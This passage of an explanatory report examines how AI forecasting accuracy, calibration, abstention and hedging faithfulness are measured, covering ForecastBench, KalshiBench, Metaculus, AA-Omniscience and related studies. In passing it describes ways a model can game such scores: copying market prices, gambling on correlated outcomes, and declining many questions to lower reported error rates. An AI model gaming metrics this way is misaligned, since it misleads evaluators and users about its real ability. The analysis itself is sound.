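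Even rare leaks can affect a backtest's score. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest (lower is better), compared with 0.111 for the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Leaks affected 1.65% of the system's search results. If such a system reads 20 results per question and the leaks occur at random, about 28% of the questions will have at least one affected result.

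A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. OpenAI gave October 2023 for GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ended in November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Testing only on events after a model's release is safer, but it leaves fewer past events to use before a newer model comes out.

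### KalshiBench

KalshiBench, a backtest from December 2025 (Nel, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*), measures calibration on 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025. Nel lists October 2025 as the end of training for two of the five models, so there was little or no gap to keep outcomes out of their training data. The models received only the question and its settlement rules, then answered yes or no and gave a percentage.

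| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Wrong when over 90% confident | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 0.284 |

All five models were more confident than accurate. Claude's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, because accuracy on 300 questions has a margin of error of about five points. But Claude was also wrong on a fifth of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong on less than a tenth. The accuracies are too close to rank the models, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 60%.

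The published calibration errors (ECE) are misleading because GPT-5.2 evidently answered "no" to many questions and gave its confidence in that answer, when it was told to give its confidence in "yes". It gave a number above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers had all been confidence in "yes", its accuracy would have been about 40%, not 65%.

Nel's calculation treats "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast of "yes", so it scores a confident, correct "no" as a confident mistake. This inflates GPT-5.2's ECE and Brier score, and probably those of some other models. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse therefore has little support. The mean confidences are more reliable, because they count a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". Newer models have replaced all five, and many current forecasting systems also read the news before they answer.

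### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Each round has 500 questions. Half come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. A program writes the other half using templates and databases on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and other subjects. For example, a question might be whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today.

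Some of the events are far off, so ForecastBench ranks forecasters on the questions that have already resolved. A new entry appears in a preliminary ranking once 225 of its database questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. It joins the main ranking, which also includes market questions, after 50 days. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench in 2025, it scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, which a model could match by copying the crowd.

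Different forecasters answer different questions, so the scoring has to allow for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains how this works for market questions. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price would have earned on the day the forecast was due. On 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. A formula then converts this difference, D, to a scale on which 100 is perfect:

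index = 100 × (1 − √(D + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters' index was therefore 75.6.

| Market questions, 11 August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Copying the market price on the day the forecast is due | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
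| ForecastBench's own models, with the price in the prompt | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without it | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. On database questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), the superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Their index later fell to 75.6 because C rose; their forecasts, all made in July 2024, had not changed.

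Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to the age of those forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The latest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common, and 57 market questions is a very small sample. The 95% interval for D runs from −0.035 to −0.002 for the superforecasters and from −0.040 to −0.006 for Cassi. These intervals overlap almost completely, so Cassi's one-point lead is little evidence of greater skill. The data are consistent with equal skill or with a moderate advantage for either side.

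The prompt for each market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. ForecastBench's own models score about 16 points higher when they see this price, but they would do even better by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for 527 tests. This comparison puts the entries at a slight disadvantage because it uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. But about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard also score no higher than someone who copies the older price. An index of 70 is therefore poor evidence of forecasting ability, and only points above the score from copying are evidence that a forecaster improved on the price.

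The superforecasters also saw the market price, so copying it doesn't explain away Cassi's result. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench also compares models with the general public. The market price is another comparison with a human crowd, and it stays up to date.

### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids both problems in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the AI bots during the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions, and a negative score means the professionals won.

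| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, reports that a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 94% of the time between equally good teams. The top four individuals were still professionals, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the close result depended on selecting good bots.

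Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the contest ended, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

A forecaster can also win a contest by taking a risk rather than by skill. Suppose every question depends on an election that two parties are equally likely to win. Each event has a 2/3 chance of happening if the first party wins and a 1/3 chance if the second does. An honest forecaster gives every event a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win gives every event a 2/3 chance, and has an expected score of 0.222 if that party wins and 0.333 if it loses. The gambler does worse on average (0.278) but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second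 gambler assumes the other party will win, the honest forecaster will almost never win a long contest. Paleka and colleagues, who use a similar example, recommend testing forecasters over several periods with different starting dates, so that a single lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

### How many questions it takes

Two good forecasters often give similar probabilities, so a short test can't tell them apart. Suppose they give an event probabilities a and b, and z is 1 if it happens and 0 if not. The difference between their squared errors is

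(a − z)² − (b − z)² = a² − b² − 2z(a − b).

Only z is random, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the standard deviation of the expression is at most the gap between a and b. Over N independent questions with a typical gap of d, the difference in average Brier score has a standard deviation of at most d/√N. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives this limit and applies it to 100 questions on which two forecasters typically differ by 0.1. The forecasters' average scores must then differ by more than 0.02 to be clearly distinguishable.

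But if one of the two always gives the true probability, the other's expected score is worse by only d², or 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference g at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

N = (2.8d/g)²

questions. With d at 0.1 and g at 0.01, that is 784. If the forecasters typically differ by only five percentage points, g falls to 0.0025 and the tester needs 3,136.

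These figures are for the noisiest case, in which every event has a 50% chance. Questions with lopsided odds are less noisy, but questions that share a cause, such as an election, add less information than independent ones. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which tests AI forecasters against market prices, estimates that detecting an advantage of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

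Current contests are much smaller. Metaculus's spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Halving the width of that interval would take about 400 questions. The earlier gap of 20 points was large enough to detect with 93 questions, but the gap is now too small for tests of this size to show which side is better.

### Checks before the events happen

The consistency tests used on other probabilities can also catch some bad forecasts before the events happen. Suppose a model gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the next presidential election, and no other party can win. It should be willing to sell two bets for 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats lose and one that pays $1 if the Republicans lose. Someone who buys both pays 80 cents and is certain to receive $1.

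Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. They imagine a market that sets its opening prices at the model's probabilities and moves them as people trade. If the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This profit is zero when a and b add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, which the researchers count as a failure, and 0.04 for 60% and 60%. An error of the same size gives a larger profit when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. For example, 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but the profit is about 0.06.

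The researchers applied ten such rules to models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini failed the check on opposites 58% of the time. They then compared each model's consistency with its Brier score on events that had since resolved. The multiplication rule (the chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both) was the most informative. Models that broke it more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions written from news reports. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

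One likely reason for the difference is that a model can pass the check on opposites by answering 50% to everything. It would fail the multiplication rule, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Even so, adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy. Better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. However, models' scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, predicted their forecasting less well than their results on the multiplication rule did.

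Consistency checks are most useful for distant events because testers can score them before the outcomes are known. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Checks that involve a condition are also relevant to conditional forecasting, a current weakness of models. Alexander reports that about a year ago FRI found models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. A conditional forecast might estimate how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. Experts he spoke to thought that models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

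Only one party wins a real election, so nobody sees what would have happened if the other had won. FRI is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and continue the game many times to see how often each outcome occurs.

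## Asking models for their confidence and letting them decline to answer

Unlike a forecast, the answer to an ordinary question, such as when a bridge opened, is not a probability, so the tester has to get the model's confidence in it some other way.

### Ways to obtain a confidence

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can read the probability the model assigns to each letter from A to D as its next token. This takes only one run, but many companies don't release the probabilities, and a reasoning model has usually chosen an answer before it writes the letter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems. DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's o3 supplied no usable probabilities, and some other models named the answer in their reasoning before giving their final answer. For GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, token probabilities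 and stated confidence had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better.

In a variant called P(True), evaluators show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and record the probability of the token "true". This probability concerns the whole answer rather than its exact wording, so P(True) also works for long answers.

The tester can also ask the same question many times. If seven of ten answers give 1894, the model's confidence in 1894 is 70%. This works with any model, but it takes ten times as much computation, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

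Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, and another language model usually makes that judgement. In the simplest version, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. Here are three sets of ten answers to a question about a birthday:

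| Ten answers | Entropy by wording | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Five "3 July", five "July 3" | 0.69 | 0 |
| Five "3 July", five "5 August" | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four "3 July", three "July 3", three "5 August" | 1.09 | 0.61 |

Judged by wording, the first two sets look equally uncertain, but only the second contains answers with different dates. High semantic entropy is a sign that the model may be making up its answer. Low entropy is less informative, because a model that has learned the wrong date will repeat it every time. Entropy also isn't a probability of being right, so a tester has to convert it to one before measuring calibration.

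The easiest method is to ask the model for a number. Some testers offer words instead. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, used seven labels, from "very low" to "very high", and converted them to evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. Models tend to choose high values whatever the question, which limits the usefulness of stated confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that when five models were tested on 10,000 reasoning problems, their stated confidence was mostly above 90% even though accuracy varied a good deal.

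Finally, a developer can train a separate program to predict whether an answer is right. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten such predictors on 347,496 marked solutions from six reasoning models, in fields including medicine, finance and law. The best AUROC was 0.672, which means the predictor rated a right answer above a wrong one about two times in three. A different type of predictor had the lowest calibration error (ECE), 0.148. More elaborate designs didn't reliably beat simpler ones.

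### How later training affects calibration

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct, and also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before proposing one. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there.

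OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) then showed that post-training could undo good calibration. On part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, the ECE of the model's token probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

Those models are no longer current, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six newer models with public weights from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each model on MMLU before and after post-training, and counted the probability of all four options, not just the chosen one. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with post-training, and to 0.22 when they also used the usual chat format. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points over the same steps. The gap in calibration between the versions before and after post-training remained when they asked the models explicitly for their confidence.

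One explanation in earlier research is that post-training rewards confident answers. Developers often use a second model to score responses during training, and such models can give higher scores to confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and registered their plan in advance so they couldn't choose the analysis after seeing the results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

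The average combines overconfidence on some tasks with underconfidence on others. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging a set of answers about half of which were invented. On easier science and reading questions, all except the smallest Llama were underconfident. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

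LifeEval varies only the difficulty of its questions, whereas separate question sets also differ in other ways. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It predicts the age at death, then gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The tester calculates the true probability from American life tables. For each age in the range, the tester multiplies the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then adds the results. The tester can then compare the model's confidence with an exact value without waiting for an outcome.

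For a range of one year either side, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was only 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. But the two groups of models behaved very differently:

| LifeEval, all ranges | True chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
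| Six other models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3 showed the most extreme hard-easy effect on LifeEval. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost one point for every point of added difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by only 0.05 points. The effect is therefore mainly a weakness of the models without written reasoning. However, the reasoning models were also newer or larger than most of the others, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

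Some hard-easy effect is almost inevitable because confidence tracks accuracy imperfectly, so it usually changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. The study's exclusions may also have affected the averages. The researchers dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and kept only questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which left 86 of the 230 logic problems. If models failed to finish the hardest problems, the remaining ones were easier than the full set.

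LifeEval tests an unusual skill, and a model that has memorised the life tables has an advantage. Stronger models have since replaced all 11 models tested, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

### Old tests, new tests and Humanity's Last Exam

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 for their confidence on five benchmarks. The models were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge (school science questions from 2018, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and MMLU (2020), but poorly calibrated on StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA, which date from 2021 to 2024.

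The age of a test probably matters less than how well models do on it, because consistently high stated confidence raises ECE less when accuracy is high. Across the five benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's calibration error fell almost perfectly linearly as its accuracy rose (a correlation of −1). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was −0.69, which suggests that its confidence varied more with difficulty.

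Mei and colleagues could vary the length of reasoning in two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and found that longer reasoning had mixed effects. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more. On questions that the models got wrong however long they reasoned, longer reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers, and ECE rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude.

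Models can look badly calibrated on a hard test. When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, the models tested answered fewer than one question in ten correctly and had calibration errors above 70%. The exam reports the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

Low accuracy accounts for much of that figure. A model that gives 90% confidence on every question would have an error of 82 points at 8% accuracy, but 20 points at 70% accuracy. A lower calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence of better self-assessment unless accuracy stayed the same.

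Many current results don't include a calibration error. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis, for example, uses HLE-Diamond, a revised, 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a language model marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share that are right. We therefore can't tell from rising HLE-Diamond scores whether models' calibration has improved too.

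### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds, that call for very different levels of confidence. Some ask where a marble ends up after somebody turns over a mug with a hole in it, and some require precise arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The last group is meant to be unknowable and includes a question about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

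ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of the 15 models three times and also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column below, calculated from the published accuracies, is the Brier score each would have received by always stating its own overall accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
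| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied, but Claude's score came more from its confidence ratings and less from knowing the answers. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence ratings were the most informative. Flash-Lite would have scored much higher by giving the same confidence rating for every answer.

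Much of the benefit probably comes from telling the four kinds of question apart. A model that gives 95% confidence on every arithmetic question and 25% on every kiosk question will do fairly well, even if it can't tell its right arithmetic answers from its wrong ones.

On the unknowable questions, strong models usually stated 25% confidence, as they should when guessing among four options, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. It could also mean that some of the questions are guessable, perhaps because one colour is common for kiosks in Madrid. The volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right.

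GPT-5's score did not improve steadily with more reasoning. It was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two scores are too close to rank. All the models tested in the benchmark now have successors.

### More confidence in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They put the same answer to the same question either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, the models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own:

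| Method of asking | Extra confidence, average of six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. They instead ask for its confidence in a new message that presents the answer as the user's. This requires no retraining and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model was asked for its confidence. Models often agree too readily with what a user says, which should have increased the error instead.

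Those improvements on MMLU overstate how much the remedy would help in practice. The experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three-quarters of the answers it had to judge were wrong. Almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration on such a set. In normal use, a model mostly gives answers it considers likely, and if it is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, lowering its confidence by 18 points would make its calibration worse.

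Tests with open questions are more relevant because they have no options to insert. On GSM8K's school maths problems and on MMLU without its options, the average gap in confidence was still between 7.5 and 19.6 points, and calibration improved on average. But for Qwen3 30B on GSM8K, the remedy changed ECE by about 0.01 or less. The remedy is worth trying on a model known to be overconfident, preferably after checking it on marked questions.

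Mei and colleagues similarly gave a model's written reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate for the original answer. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, most of all on SimpleQA, but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A neutral request to review the reasoning could increase overconfidence.

### AA-Omniscience

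Instead of stating a confidence, a model can decline to answer. Ordinary tests give it no reason to, because a guess can only gain points. AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, takes away a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The model has no web access, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. If it gets c answers right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a questions, its net score is

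100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

If a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident. A partly right answer scores zero, the same as declining. For example, if the correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partly right.

The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

i / (p + i + a).

This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, rather than among all the questions it answered.

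At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, got 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate than Claude (39% compared with 36%) but lost more points for wrong answers.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since launch is probably larger than the difference in scores. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, but 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, so there is little sign of contamination.

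Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is its accuracy minus its net score. It declined to answer or got partly right about another 9%. So when Fable didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. But the top three net scores, from 67 down to 64, all belong to versions of Fable. Since the Gemini models made so few errors and still missed the top three, each must have answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

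The ranking depends on the penalty for an error. A nine-point penalty suits a user who wants answers only above 90% confidence. With that penalty, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and either Gemini model would beat that if it got more than about 5% of the questions right. Fable might decline more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

### Why error rates and coverage belong together

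A model can reduce its errors just by refusing more. Suppose it faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on 30, and a 10% chance on the other 30. Its knowledge stays the same in every row below, and only its willingness to answer changes:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
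| All 100 | 59 | 41 | 41% | 100% | 18 |
| The 70 with at least a 60% chance | 56 | 14 | 20% | 32% | 42 |
| The 40 with a 95% chance | 38 | 2 | 5% | 3% | 36 |
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0 |

A company could advertise the third row as a fall in the error rate from 41% to 5%, but a user would notice that the model now declines 60% of questions, including 21 it would have got right.

The hallucination rate would fall even if the model declined questions at random. If it declined 30 this way, it would get about 41 right and 29 wrong, and its hallucination rate would drop from 100% to 49%. The error rate among its answers would stay at 41%, because it hadn't picked out the questions it was likely to get wrong. The error rate among answers and the coverage (the share of questions answered) together show whether declining helped.

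Three models from an earlier version of the benchmark show the difference in practice. The accuracies and net scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the other columns follow from them:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell by 18 points and right answers by only one point. Declining questions at random would have removed many more right answers, so the newer model must have been fairly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong.

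Very small models can also have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, 1%, in another earlier set of Artificial Analysis results. A model of that size is unlikely to know much about tax law or medicine, and it could reach 1% by declining nearly every question. Artificial Analysis's overall index weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, so a model that declined every question would still get a third of the benchmark's credit.

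### Questions that nobody can answer

The questions in AA-Omniscience all have answers, even if the model doesn't know them. AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, also covers questions that nobody could answer as they stand. It draws on 20 datasets, which include questions with missing details, false premises and answers that are still unknown. For example, if a text never gives Mina's age, the right response to "How old was Mina when she moved?" is to point that out.

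Its most surprising finding was that training models to reason made them worse at this, with abstention falling by 24% on average, even in maths and science. A likely reason is that such training usually rewards reaching a final answer, on problems that nearly always have one. A model that has learned to keep working until it reaches an answer may make up a detail missing from the question. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

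A later study, Golsefid's 2026 work on altered maths problems, partly tests whether reasoning training makes models worse at noticing missing information. Its two stronger models both write out their reasoning and usually noticed when information was missing, so the training evidently doesn't prevent this. But the study didn't compare the same models before and after reasoning training, so it can't show whether they had got worse.

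Counting refusals can also mislead, because a model may decline for reasons other than uncertainty. On ConfidenceBench, most refusals to answer questions about words in books were for copyright reasons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which treats a model that declines to quote *Harry Potter* as if it could not recall the text.

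## Whether reported confidence reflects the model's own uncertainty

When a model reports 60% confidence that a bridge opened in 1894, a tester can check whether its answers at that confidence level are right 60% of the time, which measures calibration. The tester can also check whether the 60% matches the model's own uncertainty about the date, which may show up as different answers when the question is repeated. Reported confidence is faithful if it reflects that uncertainty, whether or not the answer is right.

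### Calibrated but not faithful, and the reverse

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and is then asked each one again several times. For 50 of them it gives the same answer every time, and 40 of those answers are right. For the other 50, only 40% of the repeated answers match its original answer, and 20 of the original answers are right.

A model that has learned from its past results that it gets 60% of history questions right might report 60% confidence on every one. Those reports would be perfectly calibrated, but they would not show that the model's own uncertainty is low on half of the questions and high on the rest.

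If the model reported its own agreement instead, its stated confidence would be 100% on the settled questions and 40% on the others. These reports would be faithful but overconfident, because ten of the answers given 100% confidence are wrong. Their expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.10, compared with zero for always reporting 60%. Their Brier score would be slightly better, however (0.22 compared with 0.24), because agreement partly separates right answers from wrong ones.

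*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and argues that developers should aim for faithfulness, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its own uncertainty. This is possible in principle even when the model can't detect its errors. The paper reports that confidence typically separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Hedging the doubtful answers instead would still let users see them.

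This is a good argument for hedging, but a user who asks about a bridge mostly wants to know whether the date is right. An "I'm certain" that accurately reflects the model's own confidence will still mislead them if the date is wrong.

### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

The usual measure of faithfulness comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, published in 2024. A judge model rates how decisive an answer sounds, as the probability d that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone. The tester then collects 20 more answers to the same question. The model's own confidence, c, is the share of them that don't contradict the original answer. The score is

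faithfulness = 1 − |d − c|.

If 12 of the 20 answers are compatible with 1894, c is 0.6. "It opened in 1894" has a d of 1, so it scores 0.6. "I think it was 1894" scores 1 if readers take it to mean 60% confidence.

To compare models, the testers use cMFG, the average of these scores with equal weight for each level of c. A model that never hedges gets 0.5. The GPT and Gemini models of early 2024 scored 0.52 to 0.57 with an ordinary prompt because they didn't hedge. When the instructions asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to c.

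Hedging unrelated to a model's confidence can score above 0.5, although *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models on suitably hedged answers, treats 0.5 as the score for such hedging. A model that made every answer sound 50% certain would score 1 − |0.5 − c|, which averages 0.75 when all levels of c count equally. That is higher than any of the 2024 models scored, even though its hedges would carry no information. A cMFG of 0.7 could therefore reflect more hedging rather than better-placed hedging, so testers should also report the correlation between d and c.

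*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all now out of date, on ten sets of questions. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Methods that adjust confidence to match accuracy could make faithfulness worse, as happens when the history model learns to say 60%. Prompts that told models to reflect on how sure they were improved faithfulness by up to 61%. That would raise a cMFG of 0.5 to about 0.8, only a little above the score for hedging everything equally.

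All these scores assume that models use hedging words as people do. A model might say "perhaps" whenever its answers agree 90% of the time, which would be odd but still informative to users who learned what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use hedging phrases consistently in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They calculated the average agreement between a model's answers for each phrase, covering 13 models and 11 datasets. For GPT-5, these averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Different phrases also had similar averages within a dataset.

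Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but largely because the ranking included "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Models evidently distinguish hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguish "probably" from "possibly".

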